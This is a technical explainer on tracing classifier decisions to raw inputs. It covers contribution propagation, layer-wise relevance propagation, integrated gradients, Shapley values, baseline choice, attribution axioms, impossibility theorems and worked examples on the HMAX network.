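# Tracing a classifier's decision from extracted features back to the raw input

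## The problem of explaining a decision made on extracted features

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a text, to a category. Many classifiers receive only a list of numbers, called features, that earlier computations produce from the raw pixels, audio samples or words. An explanation of a particular decision can state which features raised or lowered the result, which is often easy to work out. It can also state which parts of the raw input did so, which takes more work and is usually what people want to know. This second kind of explanation is called an attribution. It gives every pixel, sample or word a number, which is positive if that part of the input counted towards the category and negative if it counted against it. An attribution drawn over an image in colour is called a heatmap.

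Landecker (2014), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Sparse Coding for Computer Vision*, gives a simple case where it matters whether a decision is explained by extracted features or by the raw input. Suppose every training photograph with a face was taken indoors and every other one outdoors. A classifier that had learned to recognise rooms would still label new photographs from the same set correctly, so its accuracy would not reveal the problem. A list of its most important features would help only someone who already knew what each feature responds to. A heatmap that placed the evidence on the bookshelves behind the person would reveal the problem.

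### From raw input to score

The raw input is a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For a grey image, each xᵢ is the brightness of one pixel. A feature extractor turns x into a feature vector z = (z₁, …, zₘ), and the classifier turns z into a single score, f(z). For a yes-or-no question, the program answers yes when the score is above zero and no when it is below. Landecker treats the distance from zero as the classifier's confidence. The score is explained instead of the answer because it can be divided into parts. For example, a score of 4 may consist of 6 for yes and 2 against.

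The extractor can be as simple as a count of the words in a document. In image recognition, it usually consists of layers. A layer is a set of units, each of which is a single number. The lowest layer is the raw input, and each unit in a higher layer is computed from some of the units in the layer below. Many units match patterns by comparing a small patch of the layer below with a stored template or by taking a weighted sum over the patch, and a good match gives a high value. In a convolutional network, the same weights apply at every position in the image, and a further step, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), often replaces negative sums with zero.

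Pooling layers sit between the matching layers. A pooling unit combines several neighbouring units into one, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum. If a max-pooling unit covers a block of 5 × 5 units, its value is the same wherever in the block the best match occurs. This makes recognition robust to small shifts, but the pooled value no longer records where in the block the pattern was.

A unit's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it, so one might look there for the evidence behind a decision. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019) show how to calculate its size in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*. If each unit of a layer takes k neighbouring values as input, and adjacent units start s positions apart, then a run of r units in that layer covers s·r + (k − s) positions in the layer below. For example, if the top layer has k = 2 and s = 1, and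 the layer below it has k = 3 and s = 3, then one top unit covers 2 units of the lower layer, which cover 3·2 + 0 = 6 positions of the input.

Receptive fields grow large over dozens of layers. The tables in *receptive field*, a software library by Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), list a size of 483 pixels on a side for ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and 1,027 for the 101-layer version. Such networks usually take images 224 pixels across, so the receptive field of a top-level unit covers the entire picture and rules out no pixels. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) showed that pixels' influence follows a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field. But this result describes the network's general behavior and does not identify the pixels that mattered in a particular photograph.

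### Contributions to an additive classifier

The step from score to features is the easy one, at least for a common family of classifiers. The simplest member is the linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

f(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ + b

The constant b is the bias. A linear support vector machine has this form, with weights chosen in training to leave the widest gap between the two classes of training examples. An additive classifier is slightly more general because it can apply a different function to each feature, so that f(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + fₘ(zₘ) + b, but no term mixes two features. Landecker points out that naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent pieces of evidence, is also additive.

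*Visual Explanation of Evidence in Additive Classifiers* (Poulin, Eisner and colleagues, 2006) presents ExplainD, a framework for explaining the decisions of such classifiers. It defines the contribution of feature i as that feature's term in the sum, fᵢ(zᵢ). The contributions and the bias add up to the score exactly, and the sign of each contribution shows which way the feature moved the score. Since the bias belongs to no feature, one can report it separately, spread it evenly over the features, or train the classifier without one.

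The sum has a separate term for each feature but not for each pixel, because the features are not additive in the pixels. Suppose one feature is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). It equals 1 when both pixels are 1, and drops to 0 if either pixel is set to 0. The value depends on having both pixels at once, so the formula does not determine how much of the 1 came from x₁. An equal split looks fair here because the two pixels play the same part, but it is an extra decision, and it would no longer be the obvious one with unequal weights, a maximum, or a product.

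The difficulty comes entirely from nonlinearity. If every layer computed only weighted sums, one could multiply the weights together and give each pixel its own term in the score. Practical extractors use nonlinear operations such as thresholds, maxima and distance measures because weighted sums alone cannot separate most real categories.

### Sensitivity is a different quantity

The gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Computing it for a neural network takes little compute and skips the features, but it doesn't explain why the classifier made its decision. *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks* (Landecker, Thomure and colleagues, 2013) shows this with a linear classifier that has two inputs and the weights (2, 2).

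The input (3, −1) scores 2·3 + 2·(−1) = 4, and the input (−1, 3) also scores 4. The gradient is (2, 2) in both cases, so by that measure the two components matter equally and the two decisions have the same explanation. But the contributions are (6, −2) for the first input and (−2, 6) for the second, so the component that raises the score in one case lowers it in the other. The gradient doesn't show this difference because it depends only on the weights, not on the input values.

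The same thing happens on real photographs. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, compared sensitivity and contribution heatmaps for a picture of a scooter. Sensitivity was high on stretches of empty street, where nothing indicated a scooter but adding motorbike-like shapes would have raised the score. The contributions fell on structures that looked like parts of a scooter. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, objected more generally that a function's derivative at a point has no direct relationship to its value there, so a score can be high where the derivative is small, or low where it is large.

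Sensitivity is still valid, and someone who wants to know which small change would alter the outcome needs the gradient. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, had an unusual chance to test how sensitivity differs from attribution, because they trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three known equations. They used the equations to calculate separate reference answers for each, and concluded that the families of methods answer different questions rather than approximating one true explanation. Their task was forecasting, but the same distinction applies to classification.

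In a linear classifier, an input's contribution is its gradient multiplied by its value, and some methods for deep networks reduce to the same product.

### Passing contributions backward

One way to trace a decision from the features back to the pixels is to treat the extractor and the classifier together as a black box, change the inputs in many combinations and observe how the score changes. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so for images such methods have to rely on samples, and Landecker and colleagues object that the explanation then depends on the sampling. They propose explaining the network one unit at a time and chaining the results, because each unit does something simple even though the network as a whole is complicated.

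Their idea is that a unit mattered to the decision if it mattered to the units it feeds and those units mattered to the decision. As a formula, with C(u) for the contribution of unit u:

C(u) = Σ share(u → v) · C(v)

The sum runs over all units v that u feeds directly, and share(u → v) is the fraction of v's value due to u. The calculation starts at the features, where C(zᵢ) = fᵢ(zᵢ), and moves down one layer at a time to the raw input. It uses the trained model and the units' values for this input, and requires neither retraining nor training images with the relevant pixels marked.

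If the shares in every unit v add up to 1, each unit passes down what it received, and the contributions have the same total at every layer. This property, called conservation, holds however the shares are calculated, which is both convenient and a problem.

A small example shows why. Take three pixels with the values x = (1, 2, 3) and two features:

z₁ = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂) = 4

z₂ = max(0, 2x₂ − x₃) = 1

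Let the score be 3z₁ − 2z₂ = 12 − 2 = 10, so that the features contribute 12 and −2. Pixels 1 and 2 each supply 2 of the 4 in z₁, so each gets half of the 12. The −2 is harder to divide, because z₂ = 4 − 3 = 1, where the 4 comes from pixel 2 and the −3 from pixel 3. One could divide it in proportion to the signed terms, which gives the pixels shares of 4 and −3, or −8 and 6 in the score. One could also count only the terms that increased z₂, which gives pixel 2 the whole −2 and pixel 3 nothing.

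| Way of setting the shares | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the signed terms | 6 | −2 | 6 | 10 |
| Only terms that raise the unit | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |

Both rows add up to the score, but they differ on whether pixel 2 counted for or against the category and whether pixel 3 mattered. In the upper row, pixel 3 gets a positive contribution because it lowered a feature that counts against the category. The upper row is arguably right for a network this small. Both features are above zero, so the score around this input is 6x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃, and the row lists those three terms. Deeper networks can't be checked this easily, and the signed shares involve a division by zero when the terms of a unit cancel exactly.

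Conservation does not single out one of the rows, and it also allows plainly bad answers. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides a linear classifier's score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For the earlier input (3, −1), the rule turns the contributions (6, −2) into (3, 1). The total is still 4, but the second input, which lowered the score, now appears to support it. The rule counts every input as support for the decision.

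The methods use the same recursion but differ in their redistribution rule, the formula that sets the shares. Landecker and colleagues at first required every share to lie between 0 and 1. Landecker's thesis, a year later, dropped that limit and used signed terms.

### Development of the methods

The line of work starts in 2006 with Poulin and colleagues, who studied additive classifiers, which have no lower layers. In 2013 Landecker and colleagues added the backward recursion under the name contribution propagation, for networks that alternate template matching with max pooling and end in a linear support vector machine. Bach and colleagues followed in 2015 with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which covers multilayer neural networks and classifiers built on counts of local image patterns. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many different rules can satisfy, and called the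 contributions relevance. A year later, Samek and colleagues grouped all three as decomposition methods and warned that no single LRP rule serves every model equally well. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) applies LRP to classifiers that may be right for the wrong reasons, including one that separates smiling from unsmiling faces. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) derived several of the LRP rules from one optimisation problem. In their account, the rules share the conservation constraint, but each stays closest to a different reference flow.

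Explaining a decision starts with choosing which score to explain, because the evidence that an image shows a dog can differ from the evidence that it shows a dog and not a wolf. The next step is to divide that score among the features, which can be done exactly for an additive classifier but requires approximation for many others. Redistribution rules then trace each feature's contribution back to the raw input, using a rule suited to each type of layer. The last step is to test the attribution against the model, for instance by altering the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how far the score falls.

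## Choosing the score, the baseline and the properties to require

An attribution divides up a single number, so its meaning depends on which number someone has chosen to divide. A network that sorts photographs into many classes offers several. Its last layer produces one value per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits s into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(dog) = exp(s_dog) / Σ exp(s_c), with the sum over all classes c

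*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the logit as the score. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a probability.

The choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a photograph gets logits of 5 for dog, 4 for wolf and 0 for cat, and would get 3, 2 and 0 without the animal's fur.

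| Score | Without the fur | With the fur | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog logit | 3 | 5 | +2 |
| Dog logit minus wolf logit | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of dog | 0.71 | 0.73 | +0.02 |
| Loss, if the animal is a dog | 0.35 | 0.32 | −0.03 |

The dog logit reflects all the evidence for a dog, including evidence such as fur that supports a wolf just as much. The difference between the dog and wolf logits, which equals log(p(dog)/p(wolf)), leaves out this shared evidence and reflects only why dog scored higher than wolf. The probability depends on all the classes and flattens out near 0 and 1. In a two-class network, raising the logit from 4 to 8 only raises the probability from 0.982 to 0.9997, so strong evidence can get almost no credit if the rest of the image already makes the class nearly certain.

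The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, usually the negative log of the probability the model gives the true class. Explaining the loss requires the correct label, and the signs are reversed, so an input with a positive contribution made the prediction worse. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) uses the loss to trace a model's errors to its inputs.

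For a yes-or-no classifier, the usual score is the margin, the signed value that the program compares with zero. If the classifier outputs a probability, Bach and colleagues subtract 0.5 so that zero again marks the greatest uncertainty. The subtraction gives the score a sensible sign, but the score still flattens as the probability nears 0 or 1. A logit or a difference of logits is therefore usually better for questions about evidence. The probability is better for someone who acts on its value, such as a doctor who treats patients above a certain risk.

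### The baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. But a pixel always has some brightness, so there is no obvious way to leave it out. The analyst has to choose a baseline x′ to represent absence, and the contributions then account for the difference f(x) − f(x′).

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. The second condition is needed because tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope can make it score zero for "elephant", and an attribution that used this photograph as its baseline could include artifacts from it. The paper suggests a black image for image models and the all-zero word vector for text models. That vector matches no real word, but it works because training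 tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

A black baseline is a poor way to represent absence when the object itself is black. Many methods multiply by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and the baseline. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, note that with a black baseline every black pixel therefore gets a score of exactly zero, even if the picture shows a blackbird.

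Chen and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network to 75.56% accuracy and computed attributions with an all-black baseline and with 1,000 random training images as baselines. They grouped the pixels by brightness and added up the size of the contributions in each group. Dark pixels were common but received very little credit with the black baseline, whereas they received a large share with the 1,000 images. Two other attribution methods showed the same bias.

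The dark pixels' low credit under the black baseline is an artefact, because it follows from the formula whatever the network has learned. The evidence that the 1,000-image attributions are correct is weaker, because the researchers judged by eye that the dark pixels mattered.

To use many baselines, one computes an attribution against each and takes the mean. The contributions then add up to f(x) minus the mean score of the baselines. Averaging the baseline images first and computing one attribution against the result takes less compute, but gives a different answer for a nonlinear score. For example, let f(x) = max(0, x), with input 2 and baselines −1 and 1. The contributions against the two baselines are 2 and 1, so their mean is 1.5. The contribution against the average baseline, 0, is 2.

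The baseline also determines which question an attribution answers, so two attributions of the same prediction can differ and both be correct. Chen and colleagues explained a network's prediction of whether a 74-year-old man would die within 15 years. When the baseline was the general population, his age and sex mattered most. When it was other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Chen and colleagues suggest grouping people by age and sex and choosing baselines from the relevant group. In a deletion test, which removes the features an attribution ranks highest, this worked better than a general-population baseline. However, the test replaced the deleted features with the average for older men, so it also used older men as the comparison.

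Some redistribution rules divide the whole score f(x) and have no explicit baseline. Bach and colleagues still interpret the resulting contributions as relative to inputs with a score of zero.

### Properties of an attribution

Once the score and the baseline are chosen, completeness gives one equation, but there are as many unknowns as inputs. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a system has infinitely many solutions. Researchers therefore require further properties, often called axioms. In the table, Cᵢ is the contribution of input i, and C(f) is the full attribution for the score function f.

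| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Σ Cᵢ = f(x) − f(x′) | Add up the heatmap and compare the total with the change in score. |
| Layer-wise conservation | Σ C(u) over layer l = Σ C(v) over layer l + 1, for every l | Add up the contributions in each layer and compare the totals. |
| Meaningful sign | If f(x) = Σ fᵢ(xᵢ), then Cᵢ has the sign of fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ) | Explain a linear score that has terms of both signs. |
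| Zero credit for ignored inputs | If changing xᵢ never changes f, then Cᵢ = 0 | Add an input with weight zero. |
| Symmetry | If swapping inputs i and j never changes f, and xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Cᵢ = Cⱼ | Explain x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). |
| Linearity | C(af + bg) = aC(f) + bC(g) | Subtract the wolf heatmap from the dog heatmap and compare the result with the heatmap of the logit difference. |
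| Continuity | Cᵢ(x̃) → Cᵢ(x) as x̃ → x | Change one pixel very slightly and look for a jump. |
| Implementation invariance | If f(x) = g(x) for all x, then C(f) = C(g) | Rewrite a network without changing its output and explain both versions. |

The row on signs covers only additive scores because there is no agreed formula for the right sign when inputs interact. Lundstrom and colleagues propose a partial one called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no contribution may be negative if the score never falls as inputs move from the baseline towards their actual values.

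Some of these properties conflict. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. If the score is always 5, the contributions would have to add up to 5, but each should be zero because the function ignores every input. With a baseline, the contributions have to add up to 5 − 5 = 0, which removes the conflict. A rule that spreads a linear classifier's bias evenly over the inputs has the same problem, because it gives a share of the bias to any input with weight zero.

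Conservation doesn't remove the ambiguity, as the previous section showed with a rule from Bach and colleagues that divides a linear score by absolute values:

Cᵢ = f(x) · |wᵢxᵢ| / Σ |wⱼxⱼ|

The rule also goes wrong when the score is negative, because it gives every contribution the sign of the score. With weights (2, 2) and input (1, −3), the terms are 2 and −6, so the score is −4. The rule gives −1 and −3, so the first input appears to count against the category although it raised the score. The signed terms also add up to −4, as does any other pair of the form (c, −4 − c).

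### Equal functions with different attributions

Rules that work layer by layer can violate implementation invariance. One such rule shares credit only among the positive terms of each sum, as some rules for ReLU networks do. If a network computes y = x₁ + x₂ by adding the inputs directly, this rule gives the attribution (3, 1) at the input (3, 1).

Another network might first compute h₁ = x₁ − x₂ = 2 and h₂ = 2x₂ = 2, and then y = h₁ + h₂ = 4. This is the same function, but now h₁ and h₂ get 2 each. The only positive term in h₁ is x₁, so x₁ gets 2, and x₂ gets the 2 from h₂, which makes the attribution (2, 2).

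Sharing in proportion to the signed terms gives (3, 1) for both networks. It runs into trouble with another pair, which Sundararajan and colleagues use as a counterexample to LRP and to DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline down the layers:

f = max(0, max(0, x₁) − 1 − max(0, x₂))

g = max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

These functions are equal everywhere, and both have the value 1 at (3, 1). The −1 is a bias, and the attribution depends on how the signed rule assigns its share. If the inputs absorb it in proportion to their terms, the attribution is (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. If the bias keeps its own share, the attribution is (3, −1) for both, which adds up to 2 instead of 1. So on this pair, the signed rule violates either implementation invariance or completeness.

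A general result explains the agreement in the version where the bias keeps its share. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that a basic LRP rule of this kind is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input if ReLUs are the network's only nonlinear units. The gradient depends on the function, not on how a network computes it.

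Sundararajan and colleagues consider implementation invariance essential because training could end at either network for accidental reasons, such as the random starting weights. This is a good argument when explaining how a model's output depends on its input. It is less clear that the argument holds when explaining how one particular network computed its score, since f and g compute it differently.

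### Integrated gradients

One way to guarantee implementation invariance is to treat the extractor and classifier as a single function and ignore the layers in between. The plain gradient does this, but it can miss an input that mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with baseline 0 and input 2. The score rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, but it levels off at x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero.

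Their method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the change in the input:

Cᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the contribution is 2 · ½ = 1. The method also divides the value of the feature max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) from the previous section between the two pixels. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0) up to the midpoint and (1, 1) after it, so each pixel gets ½.

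Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the changes along the line gives the total change. An ignored input has a gradient of zero everywhere, so it gets no credit. Linearity and implementation invariance carry over from the gradient, and symmetry holds because two inputs that are equal at both ends of the line stay equal along it. Lundstrom and colleagues describe how to split the integral over the units of a hidden layer, and those shares add up to the same total.

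A computer approximates the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total and using more gradients if it is off.

The method doesn't work for scores that change in jumps. A hard threshold has a gradient of zero on both sides of the jump, so all the contributions are zero even when the score changes from 0 to 1. Decision trees have this problem, as do extractors that assign each image patch to its nearest template.

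Lundstrom and colleagues showed that methods other than path methods, which integrate the gradient along some path from baseline to input, can also satisfy completeness, linearity, zero credit for ignored inputs and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that only path methods could, relying on a theorem from economics about sharing the cost of a project, in which greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody's share is negative. A classifier's score can fall as an input grows, and in that setting the theorem doesn't rule out paths that double back. Also requiring non-decreasing positivity restores the result for a broad class of networks, leaving only methods that average over paths on which no input reverses direction.

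### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. For a set S of inputs, let v(S) be the score when the inputs in S have their actual values and the others have their baseline values. The contribution of input i is

Cᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In other words, one switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, records how much the score changes when it is input i's turn, and averages over all possible orders. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating this quantity.

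With this definition of v, the Shapley value has the same five properties as integrated gradients: completeness, zero credit for ignored inputs, symmetry, linearity and implementation invariance. The two methods can still give different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues compare them on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline, x₁ is the smaller input, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit, (1, 0). For the Shapley value, whichever input changes first has no effect and the other raises the score to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective".

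Integrated gradients and the Shapley value differ in continuity. At (1, 1.01), integrated gradients gives all the credit for the minimum to x₁, and at (1.01, 1) it gives all of it to x₂. The Shapley value gives each input ½ at both points. It is continuous whenever the score is, because it is a weighted sum of scores. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients changes at a limited rate if the score's gradient does, but can fail to in networks with ReLUs or maxima, such as most image classifiers.

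The Shapley value doesn't need gradients either, so it can handle trees and thresholds. Its main disadvantage is the amount of computation it takes. An image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs and 10,000! orders, and even one order requires 10,000 runs of the network, so programs sample orders or switch groups of pixels together. Many of the runs also use mixtures of the input and the baseline that look nothing like the training data, and the network's output for them may be arbitrary.

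One response is to define v(S) as the average score over realistic inputs that agree with x on S. Sarpong and Commey call this the conditional value function and point out that it requires estimates of how the inputs depend on one another. It also no longer guarantees that a feature the function ignores gets no credit. Suppose f = x₁ and x₂ is always an exact copy of x₁. If both are 1 in the input being explained and average 0 over the data, knowing x₂ alone is enough to predict a score of 1, so x₂ gets half the credit. This is a mistake if the question is about the function, but not if it is about the information in the data.

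The choice between such methods matters less for scores that are nearly linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that, for a smooth score, any method with completeness, linearity and zero credit for ignored inputs equals the gradient times (x − x′), plus a remainder. If the method's output also changes at a limited rate as the score function changes, the score's curvature bounds the remainder. They take this to suggest that the usual properties are too restrictive, because known faults of gradient times input, such as acting like an edge detector, could carry over. But the bound also grows with the number of inputs, so it still allows methods to differ widely on an image classifier.

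### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked what someone can conclude about a model from an attribution. Their user wants to know how the score behaves near x, for instance whether it rises or falls when feature j increases, and sees only the attribution. A test is any procedure for answering from that information. If the two possible answers are A and B, the test's specificity is its lowest probability of answering A over all models for which A is true, and its sensitivity is the corresponding figure for B. They proved that for every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP,

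specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss that ignores the attribution already reaches equality.

The theorem assumes that feature j can vary continuously around its current value, and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that show either behaviour near x and consist of simple linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition, but linear models don't.

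The proof works because completeness ties an attribution to the baseline, which may be far from x. With one input at x = 1 and a baseline of 0, the contribution must be f(1) − f(0). This is 1 for f(x) = x, and also for a function that climbs from 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5 and then follows 2 − x back down to 1. The two functions therefore get the same attribution at x = 1, even though the first is rising there and the second is falling. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because when a model depends only on xⱼ, the contribution of xⱼ must be the same as in the one-input case.

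The theorem limits what users can infer from a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. The two properties are compatible, and integrated gradients has both. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the result, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore inaccurate.

This result largely restates the distinction between sensitivity and contribution, now with a proof. It doesn't affect readers who treat a contribution only as a share of f(x) − f(x′), but people also infer sensitivity from contributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. For sufficiently small changes to the input, the plain gradient reliably shows how the output changes, even though it isn't complete.

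The theorem concerns the worst case over all possible models, so attribution methods might do better on trained networks. The researchers first considered random functions of the form axⁿ − x and proved that, with a suitable baseline, the contribution has the wrong sign for predicting the effect of a small change between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, so they are weak evidence about whether a heatmap picks out the right region.

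Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and running the model on altered inputs to answer it. In one example, the question is whether a 10-pixel watermark affects the output. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect of more than 1% from a 5% change in the pixels, with over 90% probability and no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

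Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a less pessimistic conclusion by considering what the user already knows about the model. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other data that was still possible given the model's output at x. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative if the user knows a limit on the depth. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions in general but informative if the user knows limits on the slope and curvature. This supports Bilodeau and colleagues' point about rich model classes, and suggests publishing facts about a model's smoothness along with its attributions.

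For a sum of one-input functions, SHAP gives each input exactly its function's value minus that function's average. Yet Günther and colleagues classify SHAP as uninformative if those functions are trees of unlimited depth. An attribution can therefore divide a score correctly without helping anyone predict the model's output for another input.

Correlated inputs make attribution difficult even for simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when a single group of features is correlated, attributions to individual features can't represent some very simple functions, but attributions to groups can. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Averaging over several trained models treats such features equally but no longer ranks them within their group. Neighbouring pixels are usually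 strongly correlated, so both results are reasons to credit regions of an image rather than rank its individual pixels.

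## Tracing contributions through template-matching and pooling layers

Contribution propagation goes through the layers one at a time, whereas integrated gradients and the Shapley value treat the feature extractor and the classifier as one function. The version that Landecker and colleagues published in 2013 needs only three short rules, one each for the linear classifier, the template match and the maximum, so a reader can work out by hand how each one affects the result.

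### The HMAX network

The network that Landecker and colleagues explained is a version of HMAX ("Hierarchical Model and X"), a model of how the brain recognises objects. Riesenhuber and Poggio (1998), in *Modeling Invariances in Inferotemporal Cell Tuning*, started from neurons in macaque monkeys that respond to one complex shape even when its position or size changes. They presented the full model a year later in *Hierarchical models of object recognition in cortex*. According to Maxlab, a Georgetown laboratory that works on the model, a commentator coined the name.

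Layers of two types alternate. A unit in an S layer (for "simple cell") compares its inputs x with a template p by means of a radial basis function:

S = exp(−β · Σ (xᵢ − pᵢ)²)

The value is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the patch becomes less similar to the template. The constant β sets how fast it falls. A unit in a C layer (for "complex cell") takes the maximum of its inputs.

The version in the 2013 paper takes a grey image of 256 × 256 pixels and has four layers:

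| Layer | Operation | Inputs to each unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Match with an edge filter | 11 × 11 pixels | 64 maps of 128 × 128 units |
| C1 | Maximum | 5 × 5 positions in 2 phases | 32 maps of 64 × 64 units |
| S2 | Match with a template | 7 × 7 positions in 8 orientations | 4 maps of 32 × 32 units per template |
| C2 | Maximum | All positions and scales of one template | 1 feature per template |

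The edge filters come in 8 orientations, 4 scales and 2 phases (arrangements of the light and dark stripes), which makes 64 maps. The S2 templates are copies of C1 values from patches of training images. Before each S2 comparison, the program scales both the patch and the template to unit length. β is 1 in S1 and 5 in S2.

A linear support vector machine without a bias computes the score from the C2 features. Each feature measures how well the best patch anywhere in the image matched one template. By the receptive-field formula given earlier, an S2 patch covers 43 × 43 pixels, about 3% of the image.

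### The rules

Each unit's contribution is the sum of what the units above it pass down, following the recursion described earlier. In the 2013 version, the shares within each unit are nonnegative and add up to 1.

Feature zᵢ contributes the term wᵢzᵢ to the classifier's score. The weight wᵢ, learned in training, is a weighted sum of the feature's values in the support vectors, the training examples that determine the boundary between the classes.

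For a template match, an input gets a larger share the closer it is to its place in the template:

share(xᵢ → v) = exp(−β(xᵢ − pᵢ)²) / Σₖ exp(−β(xₖ − pₖ)²)

The denominator makes the shares add up to 1. It can't be zero, because every exponential is positive.

When a pooling unit takes the maximum of its inputs, the largest input gets all of the unit's contribution. If r inputs tie for the largest value, each gets 1/r of it. Landecker notes that ties almost never occur in practice.

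For example, two features with values z₁ = 0.80 and z₂ = 0.50 and weights +2 and −1 give a score of 1.60 − 0.50 = 1.10. Each feature's contribution is assigned to the patch that produced its maximum. For z₁, that patch consists of the inputs a and b, which differ from the template by 0.10 and 0.46. For z₂, it consists of b and c, which differ from their template by 0.30 and 0.78. In this example, β = 1.

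For z₁, the exponentials are exp(−0.10²) = 0.990 and exp(−0.46²) = 0.809, so a gets 0.990/1.799 = 55% of the 1.60 and b gets 45%. For z₂, the exponentials are 0.914 and 0.544, so b gets 63% of the −0.50 and c gets 37%.

| | a | b | c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed down from z₁ | +0.88 | +0.72 | | +1.60 |
| Passed down from z₂ | | −0.31 | −0.19 | −0.50 |
| Contribution | +0.88 | +0.41 | −0.19 | +1.10 |

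In the real network, a, b and c would be C1 units, and the same two rules would pass their contributions back through C1 and S1 to the pixels.

### Experiments on shapes and photographs

Landecker and colleagues first tested the method on a task in which they knew where the evidence had to be. The network had only two S2 templates, one copied from the corner of an L and one from the corner of an inverted L. They trained the classifier on ten images of each shape, placed at random on a noisy background and rotated by up to 5 degrees. Each test image contained nine different shapes in a 3 × 3 grid, including an L and an inverted L.

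All the test images scored close to zero, as expected when evidence for both classes is present. The heatmaps showed positive contributions around the L, negative ones around the inverted L, and none on the other seven shapes.

This is good evidence for the maximum rule and for the signs, but it hardly tests the template rule. With two templates and one winning patch for each, the colour has to fall on those two patches however the template rule divides the credit inside them, even if the shares are equal.

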